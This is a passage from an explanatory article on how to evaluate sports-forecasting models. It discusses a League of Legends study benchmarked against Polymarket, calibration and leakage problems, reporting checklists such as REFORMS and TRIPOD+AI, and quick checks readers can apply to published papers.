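The main model and its rival were statistically tied in both tests, so Guan and Tung prefer the main model because it is simpler and do not claim that it is more accurate. Both did better than a model that used only recent results, even though Guan and Tung gave that model an advantage by choosing its best setting on the test games.

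It is less clear how much recent results improve predictions beyond what long-term strength provides. The version that used only long-term strength came within 0.0025 of the main model, and the paper gives no interval for that difference.

Guan and Tung also compared their forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, for 907 games. The models used only results known when the market price was recorded, so both forecasts had the same cutoff. The market's average squared error was 0.013 lower than the main model's. By comparison, the main model's error in the 80:20 test was 0.024 lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. Excluding a sample of only 14 Brazilian games, the market's advantage was largest at the world championship, where teams from different regions meet, and close to zero in the Chinese and Korean leagues.

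This comparison depended on accurate timestamps. The official start times could be wrong by several hours, so Guan and Tung used the first frame of each game's data feed instead. If they had used a start time that was too late, they would have recorded some prices after the game ended, and the market would have appeared to predict those results perfectly.

They also checked the probabilities with a calibration slope, which is 1 when forecasts are neither too extreme nor too cautious and below 1 when they are too extreme. The slope was 0.978 over the whole walk-forward test but only 0.77 on the 907 games with market prices, all from October 2025 or later. Reporting only the overall slope would have hidden this difference. At 0.77, an 80% forecast corresponds to about a 74% chance of winning. The models had been retrained before those games too, so outdated training data can't fully explain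 the lower slope.

The study has other weaknesses. Its confidence intervals treat games as independent, although two teams can play several games in one match. Correcting for this probably wouldn't erase the market's lead. When Guan and Tung used only prices for individual games, the lead would have stayed statistically significant unless the standard error were about a third larger. They also left out 322 games from 2026, mostly from three leagues, because the records didn't show which team chose its characters first.

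Results on small subsets can reverse when researchers change the data or the model. On 86 test games from the Asia-Pacific league, the main model outperformed its rival by 0.046, with a p-value below 0.0001. In an earlier version of the analysis, before Guan and Tung adjusted the model and added eleven missing games, the rival had performed better. A p-value accounts for luck in the test games, but not for decisions about the data and the model.

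Readers can't yet check the calculations because the code and data are in a private repository, though Guan and Tung say they will release the code by publication. They also disclose that one of them works for a finance company and has traded in the market they used as a benchmark. They report probability scores but not accuracy, so readers can't compare the model with an earlier *League of Legends* study that reported 67% accuracy.

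### What checklists can catch

No standard checklist exists for sports prediction, but several from other fields cover the same faults.

Nineteen researchers from several disciplines developed REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for any science that uses machine learning. Authors have to justify their baselines, explain how they chose the final model, and give uncertainty estimates. They must also list any data they excluded and why, which would make missing draws easier to notice. They must distinguish the number of individuals from the number of rows, which would show that 180,000 balls of cricket came from only 756 matches.

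Medical researchers developed TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI as a pair, following the plan in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021). *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for authors to report and defines evaluation data as data that played no part in training, tuning or choosing the model. It also recommends assessing calibration with a plot. Because the list covers reporting, authors who used a random split could comply by describing it fully, but readers would then know about it.

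PROBAST+AI is for people who review studies. It updates PROBAST, the tool that Guan and colleagues used, and defines more explicitly how the timing of a forecast and its inputs affect whether a model suits its intended use. This matters in sport because the only task that Guan and colleagues rated low for risk of bias had unavailable inputs. They rated the same task as high concern under PROBAST's separate "applicability" rating.

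Model info sheets, which Kapoor and Narayanan of Princeton University designed to detect leakage, are narrower. Authors must explain in writing why the test data had no influence on training, why each input is legitimate, and why the test set represents the cases that the paper makes claims about. A researcher who had used rebounds from the game being predicted would find it hard to justify that input. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the sheets would have revealed the leakage in all four civil-war papers.

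| Tool | Who uses it | Faults it is most likely to expose |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Authors in any science | Weak baselines, leakage, excluded matches, missing intervals |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors in medicine | Tuning on test data, missing calibration |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers in medicine | Unavailable inputs, flawed analysis |
| Model info sheets | Authors in any science | All eight types of leakage |

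REFORMS is the best single checklist for a sports paper because it covers more than leakage. But it doesn't specify which baseline is strong enough, so a researcher could complete that item by citing random guessing, and only a reader who knows the sport would object.

Authors can also fill in a model info sheet incorrectly, by mistake or deliberately. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a false statement could reassure reviewers who would otherwise have been suspicious. Still, authors who fill one in make a specific claim that others can challenge.

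Some evidence suggests that checklists change what researchers do. In 2018, about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code and data. The organisers introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose above 75%, although sharing remained optional. Other changes in the field may have contributed to the increase.

### Costs and disagreements

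Retraining a model before every round can take a long time. Guan and Tung could do it thousands of times because each fit of their main model took seconds. If a neural network takes three hours to train, retraining it for 190 rounds would take about 24 days. Retraining once a season would take 15 hours, and the ratings could still update after every match. This is a reasonable compromise if the paper states it, and the test is still fair because the model is never trained on later matches. The result may slightly understate the accuracy that more frequent training would achieve.

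Researchers may be unable to share everything, because companies that sell odds or tracking data, which records players' positions several times a second, often restrict publication. Guan and Tung are still checking whether they may redistribute their market prices. Kapoor and colleagues suggest releasing artificial data that resembles the original. Others can then run the code and look for mistakes, but they can't confirm the reported accuracy. Researchers can usually still publish the model's forecasts, which others can check against public match results.

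Even with full access, reproducing results takes work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Kapoor and colleagues therefore don't require authors to meet every item in REFORMS, and let authors and reviewers decide which items are relevant.

Researchers also disagree about how much history to use. Davis and colleagues caution that data more than one or two seasons old may no longer be relevant, because players, managers and tactics change. They add that few studies have examined when sports data go out of date. In the Premier League example, the researcher could tune the number of training seasons, like any other setting, by comparing models trained on the last two, three or four seasons. The researcher would still need several test seasons.

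Davis and colleagues would also like researchers to publish more forecasts before matches, which prevents them from selecting favourable results afterwards. They acknowledge that results take time to arrive, that a single round or tournament is a small sample, and that journals must be willing to publish forecasts before anyone knows how well they did. These forecasts complement tests on past matches, because five past seasons give a fairly precise estimate of accuracy and a season of published forecasts can reveal whether a hidden error inflated it.

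### Checks a reader can make from the paper alone

A reader without the code or data can still learn a lot in a few minutes:

- Look for the dates of the training and test matches. If a paper mentions only "an 80:20 split" or "tenfold cross-validation", the researchers probably shuffled the matches.
- Take the most important inputs and ask whether anyone could have written down their values before the match. For averages and ratings, check that they stop before it.
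- Find the number of test matches and divide 1 by its square root. This gives the approximate margin of error: 10 percentage points for 100 matches, 5 for 400 and 2 for 2,500.
- Multiply the accuracy by the number of test matches. The answer should be close to a whole number. An accuracy of 61% on 50 matches would mean 30.5 correct predictions, so the figure must be an average or come from different matches.
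- Compare the number of matches with the league's schedule. Two Premier League seasons have 760 matches, and a dataset of about 570 may mean that the researchers removed the draws.
- See whether a bookmaker or rating system forecast the same matches. If not, look up how often favourites usually win in that league, and be suspicious of a model that beats them by more than a few points.
- Count the models in the results table and find out which matches the researchers used to choose the best one. If they used the test matches, its score is probably too high.
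- Follow any link to the code or forecasts, since it may lead to an empty page.
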